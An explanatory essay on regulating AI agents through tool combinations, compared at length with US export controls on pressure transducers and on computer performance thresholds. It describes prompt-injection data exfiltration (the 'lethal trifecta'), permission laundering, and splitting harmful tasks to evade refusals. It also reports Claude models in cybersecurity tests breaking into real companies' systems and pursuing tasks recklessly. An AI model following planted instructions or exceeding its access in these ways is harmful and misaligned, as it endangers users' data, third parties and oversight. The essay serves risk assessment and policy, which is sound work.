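# Regulating AI agents that gain tools: what export controls on combined items show

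## How export controls sort items, and what an AI agent is made of

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Most rely on a control list, in which officials define each item by technical features such as the accuracy of a gauge, the volume of a reaction vessel or the metal that lines a pump. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as web search or a company mailbox, and run so that it takes actions toward a goal. People who write rules for agents have to deal with models and tools that others will combine later, a problem export officials have faced for decades with machine parts, chips and software.

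### Dual-use goods and the lists

The hard cases in export control are dual-use goods. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) defines these as commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications. Weapons are simpler, because the US State Department requires a licence for nearly every export on its separate munitions list, whatever the buyer plans to do with the goods. Applying that rule to dual-use goods such as vacuum pumps would stop a good deal of ordinary trade, so whether they need a licence depends on the destination and the buyer as well as the item.

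A country gains little by refusing to sell something that another country will sell, so exporting states draw up their control lists together through four informal groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group chemical and biological ones, and the Missile Technology Control Regime missiles. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has 42 participating states, is the broadest. It covers conventional weapons and the dual-use goods and technologies that help to make or run them. Its members agree on the lists by consensus, then each writes them into its own law and decides its own cases, because the arrangement itself issues no licences and imposes no penalties.

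In the United States, that job falls mostly to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It keeps the Commerce Control List, and most items are on that list because of commitments to the four groups. Every entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number. The bureau's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains that the first character gives one of ten categories (such as electronics, computers or marine), the letter gives one of five product groups (equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software or technology), and the last three digits indicate the reason for control and the particular entry. Exporters normally classify their own goods. They can ask the bureau for a ruling, but misclassifying an item does not excuse exporting it without a required licence.

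An item that is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but matches no entry is classed as EAR99. This class includes many ordinary consumer and industrial products. Most EAR99 exports need no licence, though the bureau's guide *Classify your item* warns that some do because of the user, the use or the destination. The rules that apply to these unlisted goods are mostly catch-all controls.

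### One pressure gauge through the US rules

A pressure transducer is a device about the size of a coffee cup that measures the pressure of a gas or liquid and converts it to an electrical signal. Semiconductor factories use them. Uranium enrichment plants also use them, to measure uranium hexafluoride gas in their centrifuges, according to the Department of Energy's *HRP Training Aid*, a guide to high-risk property. If a manufacturer in Massachusetts receives an order for transducers from China, it can follow the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR*, which gives the sequence for working through the Export Administration Regulations.

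The manufacturer first determines whether the gauge is subject to the regulations. A US-made gauge is subject to them anywhere in the world. Most published software and technology is not, and neither are items that another federal agency alone controls. A foreign-made product can be subject to them if it contains enough controlled US content.

Three terms describe the movements that count:

- An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner, under the bureau's *§ 734.13 Export*.
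- A reexport is a shipment or transmission of an item subject to the regulations from one foreign country to another, under *§ 734.14 Reexport*.
- A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country.

An engineer in Boston can make an export by showing a file of controlled technology to a visiting foreign colleague. The bureau's *What is a deemed export?* exempts colleagues who are permanent residents or hold protected status. The regulations treat goods routed through a third country as an export to their final destination.

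Next the manufacturer looks for an entry on the list. The entry for pressure transducers is 2B230, where 2 stands for materials processing, B for test, inspection and production equipment, and a number in the 200s for nuclear non-proliferation. *The Commerce Control List*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the full text. The entry covers transducers that measure absolute pressure, meaning pressure relative to a perfect vacuum, with sensing elements of aluminium, nickel or a few other resistant materials. A transducer with a full scale of 13 kilopascals or more, about an eighth of atmospheric pressure, is covered only if it is accurate to better than 130 pascals when measuring at 13 kilopascals.

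Small differences in specifications can determine whether an item is controlled. The Department of Energy lists two absolute-pressure gauges from MKS Instruments. The 626D, which costs $1,260 and is accurate to 0.25% of the reading, is on the control list, while the 750C, which costs $1,092 and is accurate to 1%, is not. The department gives no reason, but it may be accuracy. The entry covers only gauges with an error of less than 130 pascals at 13 kilopascals. At that pressure, the 626D may be off by about 33 pascals and the 750C by 130. The 750C also has stainless steel among the parts that touch the gas, which may be a second reason. The entry's criteria don't include what else the buyer owns.

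If the order is for the 626D, the exporter next checks the destination. The entry carries the code "NP Column 1", which the exporter looks up on a chart of countries. The code means that a licence is required for every destination except certain members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the Bureau of Industry and Security lists in a separate country group. China is not among the exceptions. Entry 2B230 also lacks the exemption that some entries allow for low-value shipments, so even a single $1,260 gauge needs a licence to go to China.

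The remaining questions, who will use an item and for what, apply to everything under the regulations, including EAR99 goods, so the manufacturer would have to ask them about the cheaper gauge as well. They are also much harder to answer from Massachusetts. A Department of Justice press release, *Extradited Chinese National Guilty of Supplying Iran with Goods...*, describes how 185 MKS transducers reached Iran in 2009. They went first to China, under Commerce Department licences that the conspirators had obtained by fraud. Sihai Cheng inspected them in the Shanghai Free Trade Zone, removed the serial numbers and had them sent on to Kalaye Electric, which the United States had already named in 2007 for its work on Iran's centrifuges. Cheng pleaded guilty and received a nine-year sentence. The gauges needed licences because they were on the control list, but the scheme evaded the questions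 about who would use them and for what.

### Where AI models fall

Software and know-how go through the same steps, but their classification is easier to dispute. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has examined how the international lists apply to AI. A model could count as software or as technology. Software is listed if an entry describes it directly, or if its maker "specially designed or modified" it for developing, producing or using another listed item. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" to reach the performance that makes an item controlled.

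Both tests suit narrow systems better than general ones. If an arms maker has labelled its own data to train a model for one weapon, the link to a listed item is fairly easy to show. A basic machine-learning algorithm has many uses, so Brockmann thinks it would usually fail the "required" test, even where the finished model passed. Software in the public domain is generally exempt. Brockmann also argues that a rule wide enough to cover every transfer of general-purpose models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Border officials cannot see a model being transferred, so enforcement depends on audits and digital forensics.

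This analysis takes the model as the thing to classify. For an agent that is only one part of three.

### Model, tools and permissions

The model is the part of an agent that takes in text and produces text, though many models also handle images. It cannot open a mailbox or move money by itself. For that it needs a tool, which is a function the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model. A tool might search the web, run a program or pay an invoice.

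A loop connects the model and its tools. An ordinary program around the model sends it the user's request and a short description of each tool, including its name, what it does and what inputs it takes. If the model outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then produces another call or a final answer. A long task can take hundreds of turns. Because the program carries out the calls, it can also be set to block them.

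A permission is what a given agent may do with a tool. With the same mailbox tool, one agent might be allowed only to read messages, a second to write drafts for a person to approve, and a third to send messages without asking. An agent's configuration is its model, its tools and its permissions at a given moment, since any of the three can change without a new release.

Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 and is now the most widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools. Without a common standard, developers had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application and an outside service. Under MCP, a tool maker sets up a program called a server, which lists the available tools in a fixed format and carries out the calls. Any agent whose software follows the standard can fetch the list and use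 the tools. The maker can later change the list, so a server that had five tools when a company approved it may have six a month later.

Different firms supply these parts. The model provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains the model and often runs it on its own machines. The tool maker writes the function or the server, and might be a large software company or one person. The deployer chooses the model, connects the tools, sets the permissions and puts the agent into use. A bank that builds an agent to process invoices is a deployer, and so is an employee who connects a home-made server to an assistant on a laptop. One company can hold all three roles.

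The provider, the tool maker and the deployer each know different things about an agent. A provider tests its model before it can know every tool that customers will attach. A tool maker usually cannot tell which model will call its function, or what other tools that model has, just as an exporter of pressure gauges knows little about the customer's plant. The deployer is in the best position to see the whole configuration, but may know far less than the provider about how the model behaves.

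### The shared problem, and a difference in aim

A control list classifies items individually, even though people use them together. A pressure transducer cannot enrich uranium by itself, but it can help do so in a plant that also has centrifuges, pumps, pipework and uranium gas. The Commerce Control List has some rules for sets. For example, a kit of firearm parts takes the most restrictive classification among its parts, and a complete gun in pieces is classified as a gun. But the kit rule covers only parts that sellers customarily export together, and except for a complete gun, it never classifies a set more strictly than its most restrictive part alone. AI agents pose the same problem. A tool that reads private files and a tool that posts to the web may each look acceptable, but an agent with both can publish the files. Combination risk is risk that a set of items or tools has but no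 member of the set has alone.

Export controls, however, aim to deny a capability to certain foreign users, while rules for AI agents mostly aim to make them safe for anyone to use. The gauges that went to Iran were dangerous there because they worked, but the same gauge needs no export licence when sold to a domestic chip factory. With agents, the customer is usually allowed to have the capability, and the worry is that the agent will delete the wrong records or follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email. Since this can happen to an honest firm in its own country, screening customers, the step that failed in the Cheng case, would do little to prevent it. Export control's methods for judging what an item can do once combined with others look more likely to be useful for regulating agents.

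## How a new tool changes an agent's risk

Four numbers are enough to define combination risk. Suppose an agent has a set of tools S, and let R(S) be its risk on whatever scale an assessor has picked. The deployer wants to add two more tools, a and b. The interaction between them is:

R(S+a+b) − R(S+a) − R(S+b) + R(S)

The interaction between two tools is the rise in risk from adding both, minus the rises from adding each one alone. Suppose an agent starts with a risk of 2, tool a alone would bring it to 3, and tool b alone would bring it to 4. Scoring the tools separately would predict a risk of 5 with both. If the risk with both is actually 9, the interaction is 9 − 3 − 4 + 2, or 4. A positive interaction is combination risk, while a negative one means that the tools overlap, so each adds less risk when the agent already has the other.

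*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) gives the general form for any number of elements, called a discrete derivative. The paper uses it to study how a machine-learning model's inputs jointly affect its output, but the arithmetic is the same for tools.

Adding up one fixed score per tool gives the exact risk if and only if the interaction is zero for every pair of tools a and b and every set S. With fixed scores, adding a raises the risk by the same amount whether or not b is present, so R(S+a+b) − R(S+b) equals R(S+a) − R(S). The interaction is the difference between these two quantities, so it must be zero. Conversely, if every interaction is zero, no tool's contribution ever changes and fixed scores are correct. Export officials take a similar shortcut when they give a pressure gauge one classification regardless of what else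 the buyer owns.

No one can reliably measure R for a real agent. But the formula is useful even with the crudest scale, where R is 1 if the agent could cause one particular harm and 0 if it could not.

### An office assistant gains five tools

Suppose an office assistant starts as a language model in a chat window. Its deployer then adds five tools, in this order: (A) reading email, (B) browsing the web, (C) sending email, (D) running code and (E) making payments. Each tool is ordinary for an office assistant, and a manager who considered them one at a time might well approve all five.

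In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Language models follow instructions in text, but they cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from those a stranger has put in a web page or an email. Willison coined the name "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this. An agent with all three may read a stranger's instruction, collect the private data the stranger wants and send it to them.

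Reading email (A) supplies two of the three parts at once. The mailbox is private, and anyone who knows the address can put text in it. What the assistant still lacks is a way out, provided that its answers appear as plain text. (Willison points out that even an image or a clickable link in an answer can carry data to an attacker's server.)

Browsing (B) lets the assistant send information out, because any tool that can make a web request can pass information to whoever runs the website, for example in the page address. So the assistant can leak the user's mail from step B onward, before it has any tool for sending email. A reviewer could easily miss this, because browsing sounds like another kind of reading. In the table, R is 1 if a stranger's message could cause the user's mail to leak, and 0 otherwise.

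| Tools | R |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A (read email) | 0 |
| B (browse) | 0 |
| C (send email) | 0 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A and C | 1 |
| B and C | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1 |

Starting from no tools, the interaction of A and B is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0, or 1, because all of the risk comes from the combination. The interaction of B and C depends on whether the assistant already has the mailbox. Without it, the interaction is 0, since there is no mail to leak. With it, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0, or −1, because either tool is enough to get the mail out and having both adds nothing. So even a list that gave every pair of tools a score would be wrong for B and C in one of these cases. The order of installation also determines which tool makes the leak possible. If the deployer had added sending before browsing, it would have been the sending tool.

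Pair scores can also miss a danger completely. Suppose one tool reads private files, another reads public comments, and a third posts to a website, so each supplies just one part of the trifecta. Any two of them have an interaction of 0 when tested without other tools. Once the posting tool is in place, the interaction of the other two is 1. This is because, in Gevaert and Saeys's algebra, a pair's interaction measured with other tools present includes the interactions of the larger groups that those tools complete.

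Sending email (C) adds nothing to the leak, but it brings other dangers. The assistant can now write to colleagues in the user's name. In one of Willison's examples, a message tells the assistant to forward the user's password-reset emails to an attacker, which could give the attacker access to other accounts. Harm can also occur without an attacker. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. The agent can pass every permission check because each check covers only one tool. The paper calls this failure "permission laundering".

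Running code (D) is hard to score because one tool can do the work of many. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) examine lists of approved tools that include an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. An agent that calls only approved tools can still give the interpreter a program that nobody approved. They prove that no algorithm can determine, for every input, whether such an agent will run a particular dangerous program. Their proof uses an agent that starts an ordinary program and runs the dangerous one only if the ordinary one finishes. To predict what this agent will do, an assessor would have to predict whether the ordinary program finishes, which is the halting problem and can't be solved in general by any algorithm.

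The proof concerns worst cases, and real agents have time limits and finite memory. Franco and Gershenson find that the question is computable under such limits, but in general impractically hard. A deployer can also restrict what the interpreter can reach. Code that runs on a sealed machine, with no network and no company files, adds far less risk than the same code on the company's main server.

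For this reason Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes an agent by its environment as well as its model, tools and privileges. Code that an agent runs can use whatever access the environment offers, including passwords and keys that someone has left in its settings. Goel, who works at Microsoft, built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools: reading files, writing files, running system commands, making web requests and starting automated software pipelines. Without safeguards, the agent ran ten times in each of four scenarios:

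- In a task that needed only the file tools, it went beyond them and used system commands in 40% of runs.
- In 90% of runs it followed instructions planted in files.
- When the environment contained secret keys, it behaved unsafely in every run.
- When a pipeline script could send secrets out, it again behaved unsafely in every run.

Ten runs per scenario is a small sample. Goel also compared the agent with and without safeguards, rather than with and without each tool, so the results do not provide the four numbers needed for the interaction formula.

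Making payments (E) would score highly on any list, since a single wrong payment costs money. It also creates a danger outside the trifecta. If an assistant can read email and make payments, a stranger can get money from the company by emailing a convincing false invoice, without any private data leaving the company. Meta's "Rule of Two", a later permission rule for agents, is broader than the trifecta here because it also counts tools that change something. If the assistant can also run code, it could pay a thousand such invoices before anyone looks at the account.

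A deployer may not be able to rely on the model to notice a harmful combination and refuse. Kothamasu and colleagues, whose work Franco and Gershenson cite, tested a similar case by splitting harmful tasks into parts that looked harmless and giving each part to a model in a separate session. Refusal rates were 88.3% to 96.4% for the complete tasks and 5.5% to 16.6% for the split ones. An agent that works in one continuous session may do better because it can see its earlier steps, but it would have to recognise the harmful combination every time. Willison is sceptical of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because attackers can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

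### Counting the combinations

The assistant's five tools form 10 pairs and 31 non-empty sets. Twenty tools would form 190 pairs and 1,048,575 non-empty sets. An agent with n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, so each new tool roughly doubles the number of sets. At one minute per set, checking all the sets for twenty tools would take about two years of continuous work.

Different permission levels increase the number of configurations further. If each tool can be absent, read-only, subject to approval or unrestricted, five tools allow 1,024 configurations and twenty allow about 1.1 trillion.

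An assessor can skip most of these checks if adding a tool never makes an agent safer. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models an agent's abilities as rules, each listing the capabilities that together make another one available. Spera proves that combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one. The proof needs only two harmless capabilities and a rule under which having both leads to a forbidden third. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades. Spera's company has a provisional patent on the method.

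In this model, every subset of a safe set is also safe. The assessor therefore needs only a list of the smallest unsafe sets, and can reject any configuration that contains one of them. If the code that the office assistant runs can reach the internet but its payments cannot carry messages, 14 of its 31 possible sets of tools allow the mail leak. Each of these 14 sets contains at least one of three pairs: reading email with browsing, with sending email, or with running code. The assessor needs to list only those three pairs.

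The list is hard to write. Someone first has to know which capabilities combine to produce which others, and decide which outcomes to forbid. Spera shows that even with those rules, checking whether a set is one of the smallest unsafe ones is computationally hard in the worst case. The assumption that tools never make an agent safer can also fail. Some tools take backups or ask a person to confirm an action, and removing one of those could make a safe agent unsafe.

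Spera also looked at 900 recorded runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks. In 42.6% of the runs, at least one step needed several capabilities at once. Such a dependency is usually harmless. In Spera's example, a travel assistant needs both a flight booking and a hotel booking before it can issue an itinerary. We can therefore infer little from this figure about how often combinations are dangerous, but it suggests that looking at tools one at a time would miss much of how agents work.

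### The tools that developers install

The office assistant gains tools for reading before tools for acting, and agents in general have moved in a similar direction. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tracked this change from November 2024 to February 2026 using public MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents.

Stein collected 73,338 possible MCP servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of such servers. Removing duplicates, unpopular entries and projects that turned out not to be servers left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the model. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools and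 agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time. Stein estimated use from monthly download counts in the main package registries for JavaScript and Python.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. They make up only 36% of published tools, so developers install them more often, on average, than other tools. Servers that can make payments are a small part of the total, but their number rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

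General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, although human checkers agreed with the model less often on this label (72% of the time). The rise matters because a general-purpose tool has no single risk to score. Stein contrasts a tool that transfers cryptocurrency, whose risk is clear, with a browser tool that can download either a file the user needs or malware.

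AI also helps build the tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein counted only labelled traces, such as a coding agent's name in the project history, so the true share is probably higher. But a single trace was enough for a server to count, so AI may have helped only slightly with some of them. Over roughly the same period, the number of public tools grew from about 4,900 to 177,000, far more than any office could classify by hand.

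The figures for use are much less certain than those for published tools. They are based on downloads, and a developer may download a tool and never run it. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one popular tool for reading and nine unused ones for acting, this method exaggerates the share of action tools. The data also leave out private tools and many servers that run remotely, and they overrepresent software developers.

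Stein notes that some actions are harmful only in combination. The biggest gap in the data on this risk is that download counts do not link servers to agents, so they cannot show how many agents have, for example, both a mailbox and a browser.

The number of tool combinations can grow quickly. Connecting a server with nine tools, about the average in the study, to the five-tool assistant would raise the assistant's number of tool pairs from 10 to 91. Sometimes a single server provides a risky combination by itself. Willison describes one from GitHub that could read public comments, read private code and publish the results. Since a model provider cannot know which servers its customers will connect, it could rate a model by the tools a customer might give it, much as export officials have rated computers by the processors a buyer could add.

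### Access that nobody meant to give

A tool list also may not show everything an agent can reach. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

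In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests. In four runs, a model could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. Another model published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. A third broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

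The tests were meant to measure the ability to break into computers, which would have done no harm on a sealed network. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is the company's own judgement, and it cannot rerun the case to check, but a model with no route to the internet could hardly have attacked those organisations. An assessor who relied on the written description would have calculated R for the wrong set, because S has to include everything the agent can reach, whether or not anyone meant to provide it.

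Correct paperwork would not have been enough either. In a separate test mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), UK AI Security Institute staff deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model still took unauthorised actions there.

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it put more weight on the models' behaviour, concluding that they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. To compare models, its researchers built a simulated version of such a test. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic advises caution about the exact rates, because the automated system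 running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and models that took the situation for a simulation were right. But the gap between models is large, so each value of R applies to only one model, and a deployer who replaces the model has to reassess every combination, even if the tools stay the same.

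## Thresholds for single machines, and the clustering that defeated them

From 1991 the US Commerce Department rated computers by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and required a licence to export any above a set threshold. Engineers use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft, but meteorologists also use them to forecast the weather.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes the old calculation and its replacement. Under the old one, the exporter first worked out how many operations a second each computing element could perform. An element is typically an arithmetic unit, and one chip can hold several. The exporter then adjusted each rate for the number of bits the element handled at a time. A 64-bit element kept its full rate, and a 32-bit element kept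 two-thirds. Finally, the exporter added the adjusted rates together at a discount. If the elements shared memory, the fastest counted in full and the others at 75%, so four equal elements rated 3.25 times as much as one. Elements without shared memory counted for less as their number grew, and any after the 256th counted for at most 30%.

The formula therefore covered only some combinations. Exporters had to add up elements that were specially designed to work together or were connected by special hardware. If a buyer later joined twenty office computers with ordinary network cable, nobody had to calculate a rating for the result.

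McLoughlin and Fergusson (2003), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, show that the threshold rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002. From 1996, the figures in their table are for civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia. Military buyers in those countries faced a lower threshold until August 2000.

| Date | Licence line (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
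| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Officials kept raising the threshold because ordinary products kept reaching it. By 2001 most new desktop computers rated between 2,000 and 6,000 MTOPS, which would have classed them as supercomputers in 1994.

### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

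In a cluster, independent computers share one job over a network. Software splits the calculation into parts, sends a part to each computer and combines the results. Suppose R is 1 for computing power above 28,000 MTOPS and 0 for anything less. In a very simple case of combination risk, thirty desktop computers would each score 0, but a cluster of the same thirty could well score 1.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Export Controls* (2000) that the licensing system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines. Commerce's own technical advisers had reported in May 1999 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had confirmed this in February 2000. That August the president set the threshold at 28,000 anyway, just above the rating of an eight-processor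 machine that manufacturers expected to sell widely by early 2001.

Linking the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost. The software was easy to get, and universities around the world taught students how to program such systems. Commerce had already listed one computing centre in India as a buyer that might divert goods to weapons programmes, and that centre was advertising its own design for clusters of workstations.

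Clusters had drawbacks, though. They performed at best about a third as well as the leading purpose-built parallel machines. A cluster's performance was less than the sum of its computers' ratings, because the computers lost time handing out tasks and exchanging results. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. This was less of an obstacle in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap. Some calculations cannot be split among computers, and for those a threshold on single machines might still have worked.

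The audit also looked at how the White House had justified the new threshold. A 1998 law required the president to address all potential military uses of computers at the new level. The August 2000 report covered 22 uses. A study sponsored by Defense and Commerce listed 172 that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000, the range just freed for civilian buyers. Defense officials had taken 3 of the study's 10 categories and said they lacked the resources for a review of their own. Some of the 172 may not have needed machines as fast as the ones they ran on, but the figure gives an idea of how many different dangers officials were trying to handle with a single threshold.

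Commerce's advisers had considered three other measures:

- Counting processors was simpler, but no more accurate, and experts could not agree on what a processor was.
- Measuring the power a computer used in relation to its speed and the size of its box gave different scores to equally capable machines in different boxes.
- A standard speed test gave results that changed with the operating system, which the exporter might not know. Some industry representatives also expected designers to find ways around any test.

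All three still rated one machine at a time, so none would have dealt with clusters. GAO collected nine further ideas from experts but did not test whether they would work. One was to raise the threshold to the level clusters could reach, which would have made the rule consistent by dropping controls on everything below that level. Another was to control the network hardware, but factories around the world already made it cheaply.

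### Four slots and one processor

Another of the nine ideas, to rate a computer by its attainable performance, comes closer to the problem of an agent that gains tools. Attainable performance means what the computer could do with every slot filled. GAO gives the example of a computer that has slots for four processors but ships with only one. The exporter would probably need no licence, because the rules rated the machine as shipped. The buyer could then buy three more processors, none of them controlled, and plug them in. Under the proposed rule, the exporter would have to rate the machine with all four slots full.

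According to the audit, a processor due in autumn 2000 was rated at 6,100 MTOPS, and a computer with four of them at about 24,000. Under the earlier threshold of 20,000, such a computer would have needed a licence if rated at its full potential, but not as shipped. Under the new threshold of 28,000, it needed no licence either way.

Supporters argued that the change would stop buyers from increasing a machine's power without the government's knowledge. It would also work with any measure of performance, even if MTOPS were replaced. Critics replied that buyers could still link machines or fit faster chips after delivery, and that different people would apply the rule inconsistently. Some doubted that the computer industry would accept it.

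The objection about clusters is correct, but it applies equally to every rule that rates single machines. Rating each machine as if all its processor slots were full would at least have closed an easier route than clustering. Faster chips are a more serious problem for this idea. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the one expected a few months later rated 6,100. If the slots accepted the newer chip, the machine's maximum would have risen by half or more soon after the sale. Buyers who never meant to fill the slots would also have had to wait for a licence.

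US rules applied the idea to some parts. In the 2006 text, the Bureau of Industry and Security controlled circuit assemblies designed to combine processors if the combination could exceed the limit. It exempted assemblies made for a product family whose "maximum configuration" stayed below that limit. Under a further rule, exporters could not use the main licence exception for computers to ship upgrades that they knew would push a machine past the limit for the buyer's country.

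### The agencies' replies, and two more increases

The Department of Energy supported GAO's call for an expert panel. Commerce and Defense broadly agreed with GAO about clusters and the weakness of MTOPS, but said they were already studying these questions and needed no panel. Neither department supplied evidence of these studies when GAO asked for it. Defense also rejected the criticism about military uses, saying that such uses were "almost ubiquitous" and that many could run on almost any computer. If so, it is hard to see what a threshold of 28,000 MTOPS, or any other threshold, was protecting.

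GAO later recorded that, in response to one of its recommendations, Commerce's advisers convened a panel in 2004, which agreed on a new measure. It also recorded that Defense never carried out the other recommendation, to work out what countermeasures the United States needed against foreign militaries with better computers.

In January 2001 the president raised the line to 85,000, this time based on the clusters that Defense expected to be possible by the end of the year. Westin (2001), in *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, told the Senate on GAO's behalf that the change would also remove an early warning. Since 1998 exporters had had to notify Commerce of sales above a second, lower line. By September 2000 they had sent 3,764 notices, and Commerce had asked for a licence application in 204 of these cases. It refused 12 applications and returned 153 without a licence, some because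 information was missing, so we can't tell how many of the sales were dangerous. Still, the notices let officials review sales that fell below the licensing line. The January change set both lines at 85,000, so no sale could fall between them.

A year later the threshold rose to 190,000 MTOPS. The White House had predicted that ten named companies would be selling 32-processor servers of about that rating by early 2002. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server in May 2002. The audit also cites a 2001 Energy Department review, which found that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would already be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. Defense officials said the 190,000 figure had been determined by the market and by what the administration believed it could control.

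By then the government was also divided over whether clusters had defeated the controls. The State Department held that they had, because clusters could do the same work in the vast majority of applications. An October 2001 Defense study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of stand-alone machines from US vendors and did not justify decontrolling every class of fast computer. Officials within Defense disagreed with one another. Commerce quoted the 2000 finding back to the auditors, who answered that clusters were still slower and took more effort to use, and that a higher threshold spared users these drawbacks. Calling the controls "ineffective" overstates the evidence. They could make some military computing slower and more laborious, but they could not prevent most of it.

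### Adjusted Peak Performance

The measure that replaced MTOPS in 2006 is called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The exporter finds each processor's peak rate R, counting only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, and multiplies it by a weight W:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which work on whole rows of numbers at once and were typical of specialised supercomputers, and 0.3 for all other processors. The new licence threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops, where one weighted teraflop is a trillion weighted operations per second.

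Under the formula, exporters must add up the performance of processors that are specially designed to work together and share memory, or that are connected by specially designed hardware. They must not add up the performance of processors connected by local or wide area networks, or by any link that software provides. The Bureau of Industry and Security mentions a chip, expected by the end of 2007, with an APP of 0.0384. Twenty of these in one machine would have rated 0.768, just enough to need a licence, while twenty single-chip computers joined by an office network would have had no combined rating.

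The bureau left out such clusters on purpose, because it wanted to control specially built machines, which few firms could make. It cited Chinese clusters on a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers as a reason for setting the line as high as 0.75. It expected licence applications for fast computers to fall by about 90%.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold...* (2006) found that 28 of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed since the 2002 increase would no longer need a licence, and that officials had not documented how they chose the 0.75 threshold. Defense replied that controls could not prevent an adversary from using computers for weapons work, only limit its access to the most efficient and reliable ones. Commerce pointed out that 360 of the 500 fastest computers were now clusters.

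*Export Controls for High Performance Computers* and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation...*, two rules reposted by the compliance firm Visual Compliance, raised the threshold again after reports to Congress in 2011 and 2016. In 2022 and 2026, US officials again regulated assembled computing systems, with rules that depend on what the system is for.

### Testing a model with its tools attached

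The European Union's AI Act has a threshold much like the one for MTOPS. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. That figure stays the same whatever tools a customer connects later.

The counterpart of attainable performance for an AI model is what it can do with the strongest tools a user could plausibly give it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for testing this. Developers can follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those with the most capable models agree to test them with tools and scaffolding, which is the program that runs the loop between a model and its tools. The set-up should be at least as good as one a realistic attacker could build, and should also match how customers are expected to use the model. If access to more tools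 later materially changes the model's capabilities, the developer has to update its risk report.

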